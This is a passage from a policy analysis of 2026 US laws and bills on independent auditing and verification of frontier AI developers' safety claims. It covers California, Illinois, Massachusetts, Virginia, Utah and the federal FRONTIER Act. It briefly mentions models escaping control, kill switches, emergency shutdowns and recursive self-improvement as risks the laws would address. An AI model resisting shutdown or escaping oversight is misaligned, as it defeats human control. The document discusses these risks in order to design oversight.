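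Guidance could fix several of the Act's weaknesses without a new law. The agency could recommend a level of assurance, explain which business relationships it regards as financial interests, and ask auditors to state whether they tested the developer's risk claims or only reviewed the process behind them. Developers could ignore this advice, but they would then find it harder to argue that their auditors had followed best practices. The agency must charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act, so it has a way to pay for specialist staff.

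The agency must also decide which federal rules, if any, can replace the state's own. A developer counts as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the requirements of a designated federal regime. Unlike California and New York, Illinois will accept only a regime that includes independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. Those audits must cover incident reporting as well as the assessment of catastrophic risks, so Illinois requires more of a federal audit in this respect than of its own.

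From January 2029, the agency must send legislators an annual report, which can recommend changes to the Act. Few audits may be public when it writes the first report, so evidence about how well the audits work may not be available until 2030.

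## California's auditor register and state-designated verifiers

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two California laws that regulate AI auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a compulsory register for anyone who sells certain kinds of AI audit. Senate Bill 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Illinois will require developers to hire one, but no official there will check beforehand whether the auditor is competent.

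Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, argued that the state couldn't expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The two laws still allow developers to assess their own work. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom told officials to carry them out early and to study whether verification should become compulsory.

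### Who may sell an audit

From 1 January 2029, anyone offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" must be registered with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, describes minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute, so the register isn't only for frontier AI.

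The definition fits compliance claims better than capability claims. Someone who checks whether a developer followed its frontier AI framework would need to register, because they are examining controls that state law requires, but a biologist who tries to get dangerous answers out of a model is testing the model itself and probably wouldn't need to.

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and supplies its contact details, any certifications and a description of its services. It must also list the California laws it audits against and provide a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that auditors must report important changes within 90 days. None of these requirements tests the auditor's competence, although a customer could learn something from a vague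 procedure or a short list of certifications.

The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor can't do an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It can't evaluate its own earlier work.
- It can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.
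- It can't seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

California's ban on conflicting interests is broader than Illinois's and plausibly covers a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture. It presumably doesn't cover the ordinary audit fee or the hope of being rehired next year, because that would disqualify almost every paid auditor. The client can therefore still punish an honest auditor by replacing it.

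The rule about jobs became weaker as the bill moved through the Legislature. An earlier version barred an auditor from working for a client until 12 months after the audit, but the final version apparently lets the auditor start negotiating for such work as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues want two cooling-off periods, but California has kept only the one for people who move from the developer to the auditor.

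### Reports, accountants and removal

Each audit report must give the scope and objectives, the results with supporting documents, and remedies. The auditor signs and dates a statement that it followed the law, then gives the report to the client. The official digest mentions no duty to send the report to the state or publish it.

Mondaq notes that auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. This is an advantage over the Illinois Act, which lets developers restrict copying and note-taking. An investigator in California could reconstruct years later how an auditor reached its conclusion, if the auditor collected proper evidence. But auditors will also have to keep these sensitive records secure for that long.

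Licensed accountants and accounting firms that meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the registration and independence rules. If the agency decides that one of them has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This arrangement avoids regulating accountants twice, since they already have professional rules on independence. However, the board's expertise is in accounting, and it might struggle to judge whether an auditor had understood a developer's safety tests. The exemption could matter a great deal if large accounting firms do much of the auditing.

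Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement body. AB 1405 also forbids auditors from retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing.

A small specialist firm removed from the register would lose most of its California business, but a large accounting firm could lose its AI audits with little effect on its revenue. The threat of removal also depends on the agency learning of misconduct. Members of the public will rarely see an audit report, let alone the evidence behind it, so useful complaints will have to come mostly from employees of the auditor or the client. New York City's experience with its hiring law suggests that an agency that waits for complaints may receive very few. Nothing in the digest requires California's agency to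 repeat any of an auditor's work.

### How an auditor becomes an IVO

SB 813 comes closer to accreditation than the auditor register does. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements and criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency can therefore reject an applicant whose tests are too weak, whereas the register will include anyone who supplies the required information and pays the fee.

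When it writes the criteria, the agency must consider at least four things: whether the organisation can assess a model's risks and identify the right measures, whether it has staff with enough technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from the control of the company it assesses. That company may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

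These are only minimum topics, so how strict the criteria are depends largely on what the agency writes. It could require applicants to find dangers that officials had planted in a test model, or it could accept a list of staff with doctorates. The Act also applies the criteria to models "in operation", which could include a model that a developer uses only internally but fits a model still in training less well.

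The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, poor documentation, failure to follow appropriate standards, cybersecurity lapses, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence, and material misrepresentations in an audit report. But the Act doesn't give the agency a right to receive audit reports, so it may never see a misrepresentation in one.

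Working groups will advise the agency, and they must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the models work and where a test could go wrong, but they would also help decide who is fit to check their employers. Including competitors may help a little, because a company has no reason to want a lenient verifier for its rivals, but they might all prefer lenient verifiers in general.

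### What SB 813 leaves out

The Act states that no one has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate a model in California. It also gives IVOs no right of access to models, so a developer that hires one can decide by contract what the IVO may examine.

The state learns little about the models either. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes to its application and relevant changes to its governance and funding. It doesn't have to include any findings about models. An IVO that discovered a model helps people make biological weapons could tell only the developer and still file a complete report.

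The best testing organisations may not fit the Act's definition of an IVO. The Act describes an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits for others. Under a later section, however, an IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law to register. Legislators presumably wanted organisations such as METR, which mostly tests models, to qualify, but the two provisions are hard to reconcile.

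Funding could also be a problem. An earlier version of the Act let the state charge applicants and IVOs for the cost of the scheme, but the final Act contains neither that power nor an appropriation. AB 1405's registration fees pay only for the register.

There is still a reasonable case for starting with accreditation, because California can build a supply of verifiers before it requires anyone to use them, and so avoid the kind of shortage the EU had with medical device certifiers. However, organisations have less reason to apply, or to hire specialists, if they don't know whether developers will ever need a verifier.

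Illinois could provide some of the missing demand for California's IVOs. A California designation would be good evidence of the "demonstrated competence" that the Illinois Act requires of auditors, and the Illinois agency could recommend in its guidance that developers choose a California IVO. If developers followed the advice, an auditor that California had tested would carry out their compulsory audits. They could ignore it, though, and those who followed it would still choose which IVO to hire.

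### How the legal protection disappeared

SB 813 was originally much more ambitious. In its 2025 form, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have needed a plan for managing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, malign persuasion and models that escape control. These organisations would have certified AI models and applications, and revoked the certification of any that failed to meet the requirements.

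Certification would also have helped developers in court. If someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposed a similar safe harbour in the same year.

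The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by ten votes to none in April 2025. The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how much it changed after that:

| Version | Who would admit verifiers | What verifiers would do | Help for developers in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The Attorney General | Certify models and withdraw certificates | A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
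| January 2026 | A new AI commission | Carry out the risk plans in their applications and report on whether existing safeguards were adequate | No presumption |
| Mid-2026 | The new commission, or an e-safety commission if another bill created one | Assess AI under standards that the commission developed | No presumption |
| Final | The Government Operations Agency | Assess AI if a company hires them | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

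The state's role shrank at each stage. The private bodies' yearly reports originally had to discuss whether existing tests and safeguards could deal with observed and potential risks, but in the final version the reports concern the IVO itself. The commission was dropped, along with the duty to develop state standards for assessing models. The agency now only has to identify and consider existing standards.

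The digests don't identify who demanded these changes. The California Senate's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the January version, lists the group Fathom as the bill's sponsor, so Fathom still backed the bill after the presumption was removed. Successive drafts also brought SB 813 closer to AB 1405. By mid-2026 it used AB 1405's category of "AI auditor" and would have taken effect only if AB 1405 did too. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) credits Bauer-Kahan with a part in both laws. She could plausibly have influenced Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, but this doesn't prove that she made him give up the safe harbour. The Senate accepted the final version by 37 votes to none.

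### Should a certificate protect a developer in court?

The best argument for the safe harbour is that it gives developers a reason to volunteer for verification. A strict verifier is expensive and may reveal something embarrassing, so a company that gets nothing in return may not hire one. Offering legal protection costs the state no money, and the state doesn't need to make audits mandatory.

Another argument for certification is that it would give developers more certainty. Courts have little experience of deciding what reasonable care means for a frontier model, and a jury would have to decide after a disaster, when every precaution the developer skipped looks obvious. A certifier could publish detailed requirements in advance, so the developer would know what it had to do. The 2025 bill would also have left injured people a way to win their cases and allowed the state to remove a bad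 certifier.

Opponents can reply that the safe harbour makes a certificate too valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer faces possible damages of $1 billion, and a certificate lowers its chance of losing in court from 30% to 20%. The certificate is then worth 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million, to the developer. The developer would be willing to pay far more than an audit costs, and to switch certifiers if the first one refused.

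Higher fees would make it harder to keep the certifier honest. In the earlier illustrative calculation, an auditor with a 5% chance of being caught had to face a loss of more than $200 million to stay honest. If the certificate were valuable enough to triple the auditor's fees, the loss would have to exceed $600 million. A safe harbour is therefore most dangerous when the developer chooses the certifier, as New York's licensed garages suggest. The objection to a safe harbour is much weaker if the state assigns the certifier and repeats some of its tests.

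The presumption could also be unfair to the people harmed. To overcome it, they would need evidence that a certified developer had been careless, and the developer or the certifier would hold most of it. They might find that the certificate rested on a test of an older version of the model. Because the fines under the frontier laws are so small, lawsuits are also one of the few financial threats a large developer has reason to take seriously.

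Both sides can overstate what the presumption would have done. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already has to prove that the defendant was careless. The certificate would probably have mattered most to juries and in settlement talks, and might not have helped against claims that don't depend on carelessness, such as some product defect claims. A developer could also be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit is an incomplete deterrent with or without a safe harbour.

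Under the final Act, the fact that an audit "has been performed" to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This seems to be a modest benefit, since a developer could probably have offered an audit as evidence of care anyway. The wording is also odd because it refers to the fact of the audit rather than the result. A developer could cite an audit even if its findings were terrible, though the injured person could then ask the court for the report. Failing to follow one of the standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

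Dropping the presumption made leniency less profitable, but it also removed developers' main reason to take part. The Legislature did not replace that reason with a duty to hire a verifier.

### The governor's order

On 18 September Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which dealt with both the slow timetable and the missing duty. The order cites apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and AI agents that hacked companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed.

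The Government Operations Agency must now publish its requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months ahead of the deadline in SB 813. It must set up the auditor register by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The order refers to the register not by name but by citing section 11549.82 of the Government Code, which belongs to the chapter that the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (2025) proposed to add.

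A governor can tell an agency to act sooner, but can't normally bring forward a ban that a statute imposes on private firms. The register could therefore open in December 2027 while unregistered auditors still work legally until 2029. Neither SB 813 nor the order sets a date for designating the first IVO. If the agency acts promptly after publishing its criteria, some IVOs could be ready when the Illinois audit duty begins in January 2028.

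Newsom also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to advise him, in consultation with national experts, on whether four possible changes to the law were feasible and likely to work:

1. Large frontier developers would have to embed IVOs in their labs to conduct periodic audits and evaluations.
2. Someone independent would have to verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, under standards that an IVO had judged adequate.
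3. Developers would have to build a "kill switch" for frontier models, and an IVO would keep checking that it worked.
4. The definition of a critical safety incident would cover more cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

The first two options would make the September laws much more useful. An IVO on site could examine a model before its release, instead of arriving months later, and an IVO that verified the filings would have to address the developer's actual claims. But under the second option a private organisation would also decide whether the standards were good enough, a judgement a state might not want to delegate.

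### What the experts recommended

The agency finished its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on time, and the governor released it on 18 November. Besides Gillian Hadfield, the expert group included Jason Goldman, a technology executive; Alondra Nelson, a social scientist who had led the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of new technology.

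The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout their models' training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and assess the models continually. They would have enough access to the models to do this and would give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency reporting.

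This gives the state more control than the order's second option, because officials would set the standard and the IVO would decide only how to test whether models meet it. In practice, the two roles may be hard to separate. If the state required that a model give no "expert-level" help with weapons, an IVO that chose the test questions and the pass mark would still decide much of what that requirement meant.

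The state would also license IVOs and could revoke their licences if they lacked independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report recommends that the state consider having officials assign auditors instead of letting developers hire them. Rif Saurous of METR, which takes no payment from developers, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

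The overall structure resembles Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. Assignment would be a major departure from that model, which relies on companies choosing between private regulators. The Gujarat trial supports assignment, but tested it only together with other changes. The recommendation is only to consider assignment.

The report proposes a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project, rather than into a common fund to pay the auditors. Researchers who test AI might benefit from the computing power. The surcharge would also make a thorough audit slightly more expensive for the developer, which is the wrong incentive if the developer can choose a cheaper audit.

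Several other recommendations would give the state more information. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI development. Whistleblower protection would extend to former employees and contractors, who could include an outside verifier's staff, depending on the law's wording.

The best-known proposal is the power to order an emergency shutdown. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once it had passed. This power would depend heavily on verification, because developers' own summaries would seldom give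 a state compelling evidence against them. The report also recommends a power to limit "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models design their own successors.

Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) quotes praise for the report from the legal research group LawAI, the Secure AI Project and AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI. The governor's office supplied the quotations, so they don't show how widely people support it. AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers.

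None of the recommendations is binding. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. He leaves office in January 2027, and the new Legislature did not convene until 7 December. On 1 December he announced that he would issue another order so that agencies could begin preparing for laws that had not yet passed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, called the report "a starting point" and promised to write independent verification into law.

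| Design question | Laws signed in September 2026 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits the verifier? | Registration is enough to sell covered audits; the agency designates IVOs | The state licenses IVOs and can revoke their licences |
| Who chooses it? | The developer, if it wants one | Possibly the state |
| Who pays it? | The developer; an IVO's pay can't depend on the result | Apparently still the developer, with a surcharge for public computing |
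| What may it see? | Whatever the developer agrees to show it | Enough of the model to test it during training, development and deployment |
| Who receives its findings? | The developer | State regulators, without redactions |
| What legal effect do they have? | An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm | They test compliance with binding standards and could support a shutdown order |

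### The biological-weapons claim in California

In March 2028, the developer could publish its claim, "Our model gives no expert-level help with biological weapons", in a California transparency report. The laws now in force would let it do so without hiring anybody to check the claim, as long as it disclosed that no third-party evaluators took part.

The developer might instead hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its framework. As in Illinois, the audit might not reveal that the test questions were too easy, and even if it did, the report would go to the developer.

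Hiring an independent verification organisation (IVO) would test the claim better if the developer gave the IVO the model without safeguards. If the model then gave a detailed and dangerous answer, the IVO would tell the developer, but neither law would require it to tell the state. Its contract would probably determine whether it could warn anyone else. Its next yearly report would describe the test method but not the result.

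Even so, a developer that repeated the claim after reading the finding would find it very hard to argue that it was acting in good faith, and the Attorney General could use the IVO's report as evidence if a whistleblower revealed that it existed. But this also gives a nervous developer a reason not to commission the test, because without it the developer can go on believing its own weaker result.

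The November recommendations would remove that choice. A licensed IVO would test the model before its release and send the dangerous answer to the state, which could compare it with a standard the developer hadn't written. The IVO could still miss the danger if its testers weren't skilled enough, and the state would need someone who could tell when that happened.

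## Stronger mandates proposed in the states and Congress, and the EU's powers

Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor, though that auditor may never test a model. California will designate organisations that could test models, but nobody will have to hire them. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted to require a yearly audit and regular tests of the models. Members of Congress have proposed federally licensed verifiers who would report directly to the government. The European Commission already has the power to appoint its own experts.

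### Massachusetts: an evaluation every four months

The Massachusetts proposal is a small part of an economic development bill, House No. 5576, for which the Senate substituted its own text, Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178* (2026). On 23 July senators strengthened the section on frontier AI through amendment 471, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). It would give large frontier developers three duties:

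- They would publish a risk report at least every 180 days. It would cover the models they have released and any more capable ones they use internally.
- They would hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, under a clause copied almost word for word from the Illinois Act.
- They would hire at least one third party to evaluate their models for every category of catastrophic risk, at least once every 120 days.

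The risk report would have to contain enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the danger. A developer couldn't comply by merely stating that its model gives no expert-level help with biological weapons.

The evaluator would assess each risk itself, considering what the models can do, who might misuse them and how well the safeguards work. It would also assess how far the models could automate AI research. It would review the developer's latest risk report and state whether it disagreed with any of its claims.

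Evaluators would have a right to use the developer's most capable frontier models, which would avoid the question raised in Illinois of whether "materials" include the model. They could also ask the developer questions, and it would have to give reasonable answers. The amendment doesn't mention versions without safeguards, so an evaluator who wanted one would have to show that it was reasonably necessary. The developer could still restrict copying and note-taking.

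The evaluator would publish its own report, with redactions, within 30 days of giving it to the developer. This is a stronger right to publish than SecureBio has at Anthropic. But the amendment doesn't require anyone to send the full evaluation to the state. The Attorney General would receive a redacted copy of the yearly audit and could read the public version of the evaluation.

### Who would do all this testing

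Together, the two deadlines can require more evaluations than either would alone. A developer would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report, and could not let more than 120 days pass between evaluations. If it published risk reports 180 days apart, it would need an extra evaluation between each pair of reports, for a total of about four evaluations a year. If it published them every 120 days, it could apparently manage with three.

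Five large developers on the slower schedule would need about 20 evaluations a year, more than METR has listed in total since 2023. Developers could hire different specialists for different risks, such as one organisation for biology and another for cyberattacks. This would help small evaluators take part, but it wouldn't increase the number of people who know how to do the work.

The amendment tries to address this shortage by giving the Attorney General a year to develop a plan. The plan would set standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system and support new evaluation organisations. It would also arrange public or pooled funding, if legislators provided the money. Developers could pay evaluators at market rates until other funding existed. Pooled funding would resemble the system in Gujarat, except that developers would still choose their evaluators.

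The independence rule is stricter than Illinois's. An evaluator or auditor could not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for its management, and before each job it would have to tell the Attorney General about its funding and its other recent work for the developer. An evaluator with a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would therefore have to disclose it, and might be disqualified. It's less clear what the rule would mean for a small firm that gets most of its income from one developer's evaluation fees.

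The Attorney General could also publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on their record of finding serious risks. That could reward strict evaluators, or at least embarrass developers that hired poorly rated ones. But feedback from developers could also count towards the ratings, which would give evaluators another reason to please developers.

### Anthropic and OpenAI disagree

Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI prefers the Illinois approach, arguing that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect people from the dangers legislators fear. Google also disagrees with Anthropic over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

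Amendment 471 doesn't require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan notes that the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. Evaluations could slow a developer down only by taking up staff time, or by making it reluctant to release a model shortly before an outsider published a critical report. OpenAI's concern about staff time is reasonable, especially if other states adopted different schedules.

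Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers, and said the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison is fair, but a legislator worried about problems that only the deeper evaluations would find has little reason to settle for the Illinois audit.

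The proposal may never become law. Governor Maura Healey didn't include it in her original economic development plan, and both she and the House would have to accept it. Negotiators from the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree on the bill, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). Under the amendment, audits and evaluations would start on 1 January 2027 or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. If the bill passed unchanged, some evaluations could therefore be due before the Attorney General had written any standards for them.

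### The biological-weapons claim in Massachusetts

The developer whose 200 biology questions were too easy could pass the Illinois audit without having its claim tested. In Massachusetts, an evaluator would have to examine the model's biological risk for itself and judge how rigorous the developer's method was. The evaluator would arrive within about four months, rather than up to a year or more later.

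If the evaluator got a dangerous answer from the model, it would have to report that it disagreed with the developer's claim. The developer could ask to redact the details of the answer, but would find it harder to justify redacting the disagreement. An Attorney General who read the public report would then have good grounds to investigate the developer for a possible false statement.

The design fails if the developer picks a weak evaluator, such as one that tests for a few days with the safeguards on, finds nothing and endorses the claim. Other scientists could criticise the published method, but the amendment would give the state no right to order a second test.

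### Virginia studies licences, and Utah's bill has no audit

Virginia's House Bill 797 directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how an existing or new agency could license IVOs, and to recommend legislation. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* (October 2026), Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. Like California's designations, the licences wouldn't oblige a developer to hire an IVO.

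Utah's main frontier AI proposal, House Bill 286, was closer to the New York law than to the Illinois one. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The article doesn't list independent audits among the bill's requirements. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate after the White House declared its opposition.

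The Utah bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who has since won a seat in the state Senate, plans to bring it back. In December he took part in a panel in Washington that also discussed independent audits. But Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he described the bill as covering published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees. Legislators would have to add an outside check on developers' claims.

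### Congress considers federal licences

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Every large frontier developer would have to hire an IVO to check whether the developer followed its safety framework and to judge whether the framework was good enough.

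The IVOs would report to CAISI, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the same reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. Audits would take place twice a year, IAPP's *A view from DC* reports. (IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the IVOs as state-licensed, but Trahan's summary gives that job to CAISI.)

The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI," and he and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override.

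Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates the compliance audit from the judgement about safety and applies them to different companies.

| | Compliance audit | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
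| Who does it | A third party with "demonstrated competence"; no licence | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| What it covers | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough |

Because the Act would count AI spending, it could apply to a company that has built a powerful model but earns too little to meet the states' $500 million revenue threshold. The largest companies would need both the audit and the assessment, and the assessment would include models they use only internally.

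### How a licensed verifier would report

An applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan with its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Outdated methods would be grounds for revoking the licence. The licence could also be revoked if a verified model failed to meet the Act's standard, unless the IVO had spotted the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored.

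The developer would choose its IVO, but could not keep a bad report to itself:

1. The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will fix any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

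If new information showed that an earlier reassurance was wrong, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplementary report. It would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could then order the developer to suspend the model.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This power, combined with access to the IVO's unredacted report and supporting evidence, would address one of the main weaknesses of the Illinois audit. But the Act doesn't require the government to use the power, so its value would depend on the Under Secretary's staff and budget.

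### What counts as safe enough

IVOs would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the Act defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. At least this standard comes from legislators rather than the developer, but it would be extremely hard to apply.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits but could contribute to a pandemic costing $5 trillion. If the chance of that pandemic is 1%, the expected harm is $50 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the expected harm is $150 billion and it fails. No existing test can distinguish a 1% chance of a pandemic from a 3% chance, so an IVO would have to rely on its own judgement, and two honest IVOs could easily disagree.

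The example also shows how permissive the standard might be. Many people would reject a 1% chance of a pandemic in return for economic benefits, particularly if the benefits went to other people. The Under Secretary could settle some of these questions in advance by approving the plan in each licence application, but private organisations that developers had chosen would decide the rest.

The Act would protect those organisations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. A negligence claim like those against TÜV Rheinland would therefore fail.

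The immunity helps attract small testing firms, few of which would want the job if they couldn't insure themselves against a catastrophe. But it also means a careless IVO has less to lose. Although the Act forbids IVOs to make knowing misrepresentations, the fines in the same section, of up to $1 million a day, apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO would mainly risk losing its licence and its reputation, so the government would need a good chance of catching dishonesty to deter it.

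The bill leaves open how much developers could influence an IVO through the fees they pay it. It bans result-based pay for the yearly compliance audits. For IVOs, it instead requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, which could require a common funding pool or let developers pay IVOs directly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

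### Would state audits survive?

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still pass laws that apply to businesses generally, protect children, regulate the people who use AI systems, or set rules for the state's own purchases. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the clause matches preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) to the subjects the Act itself regulates.

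The bill doesn't define "new". The word could refer to duties that states create after the Act passes, which would leave the Illinois audit unaffected, or to any duty that isn't in the Act. Under either reading, the Massachusetts evaluations would probably be barred if the state adopted them after the federal Act. California's register would be more likely to be allowed because it imposes duties on auditors rather than developers, but a later California law that required developers to hire IVOs would not have that advantage.

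Unlike the June draft, the July bill sets no end date for the ban on state laws. It also doesn't delay the start of the ban, although the federal replacements would take time. Developers would have a year to hire their first compliance auditor. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have up to a year after the first capable IVO was licensed to comply. A state could therefore lose its power to require verification more than a year before federal verification began.

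In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the auditing non-profit AVERI called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but it wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

States would also benefit, because an attorney general who opted in could receive the IVOs' reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. It's unclear whether these would be the full reports, because one clause refers to the reports and another to redacted copies. Even so, a state that now receives only a developer's own summary might learn more from a licensed verifier than it does under its own law.

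On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change section 9 to "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

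Courts could struggle to decide which law is more protective. The Massachusetts plan, for example, would require evaluations every 120 days instead of reports every six months, and would give evaluators an explicit right to use the most capable models. But its evaluators wouldn't need a licence or have to send the state their full reports. If a court compared the laws clause by clause, a developer might have to follow the stricter provisions of each, whereas a court comparing them as a whole would have to weigh more frequent evaluations against the lack of licensing.

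Industry groups see the prospect of overlapping regimes as the main problem. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that companies need one consistent national approach, and that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses. The size thresholds largely address his concern about small businesses, as they do in Illinois.

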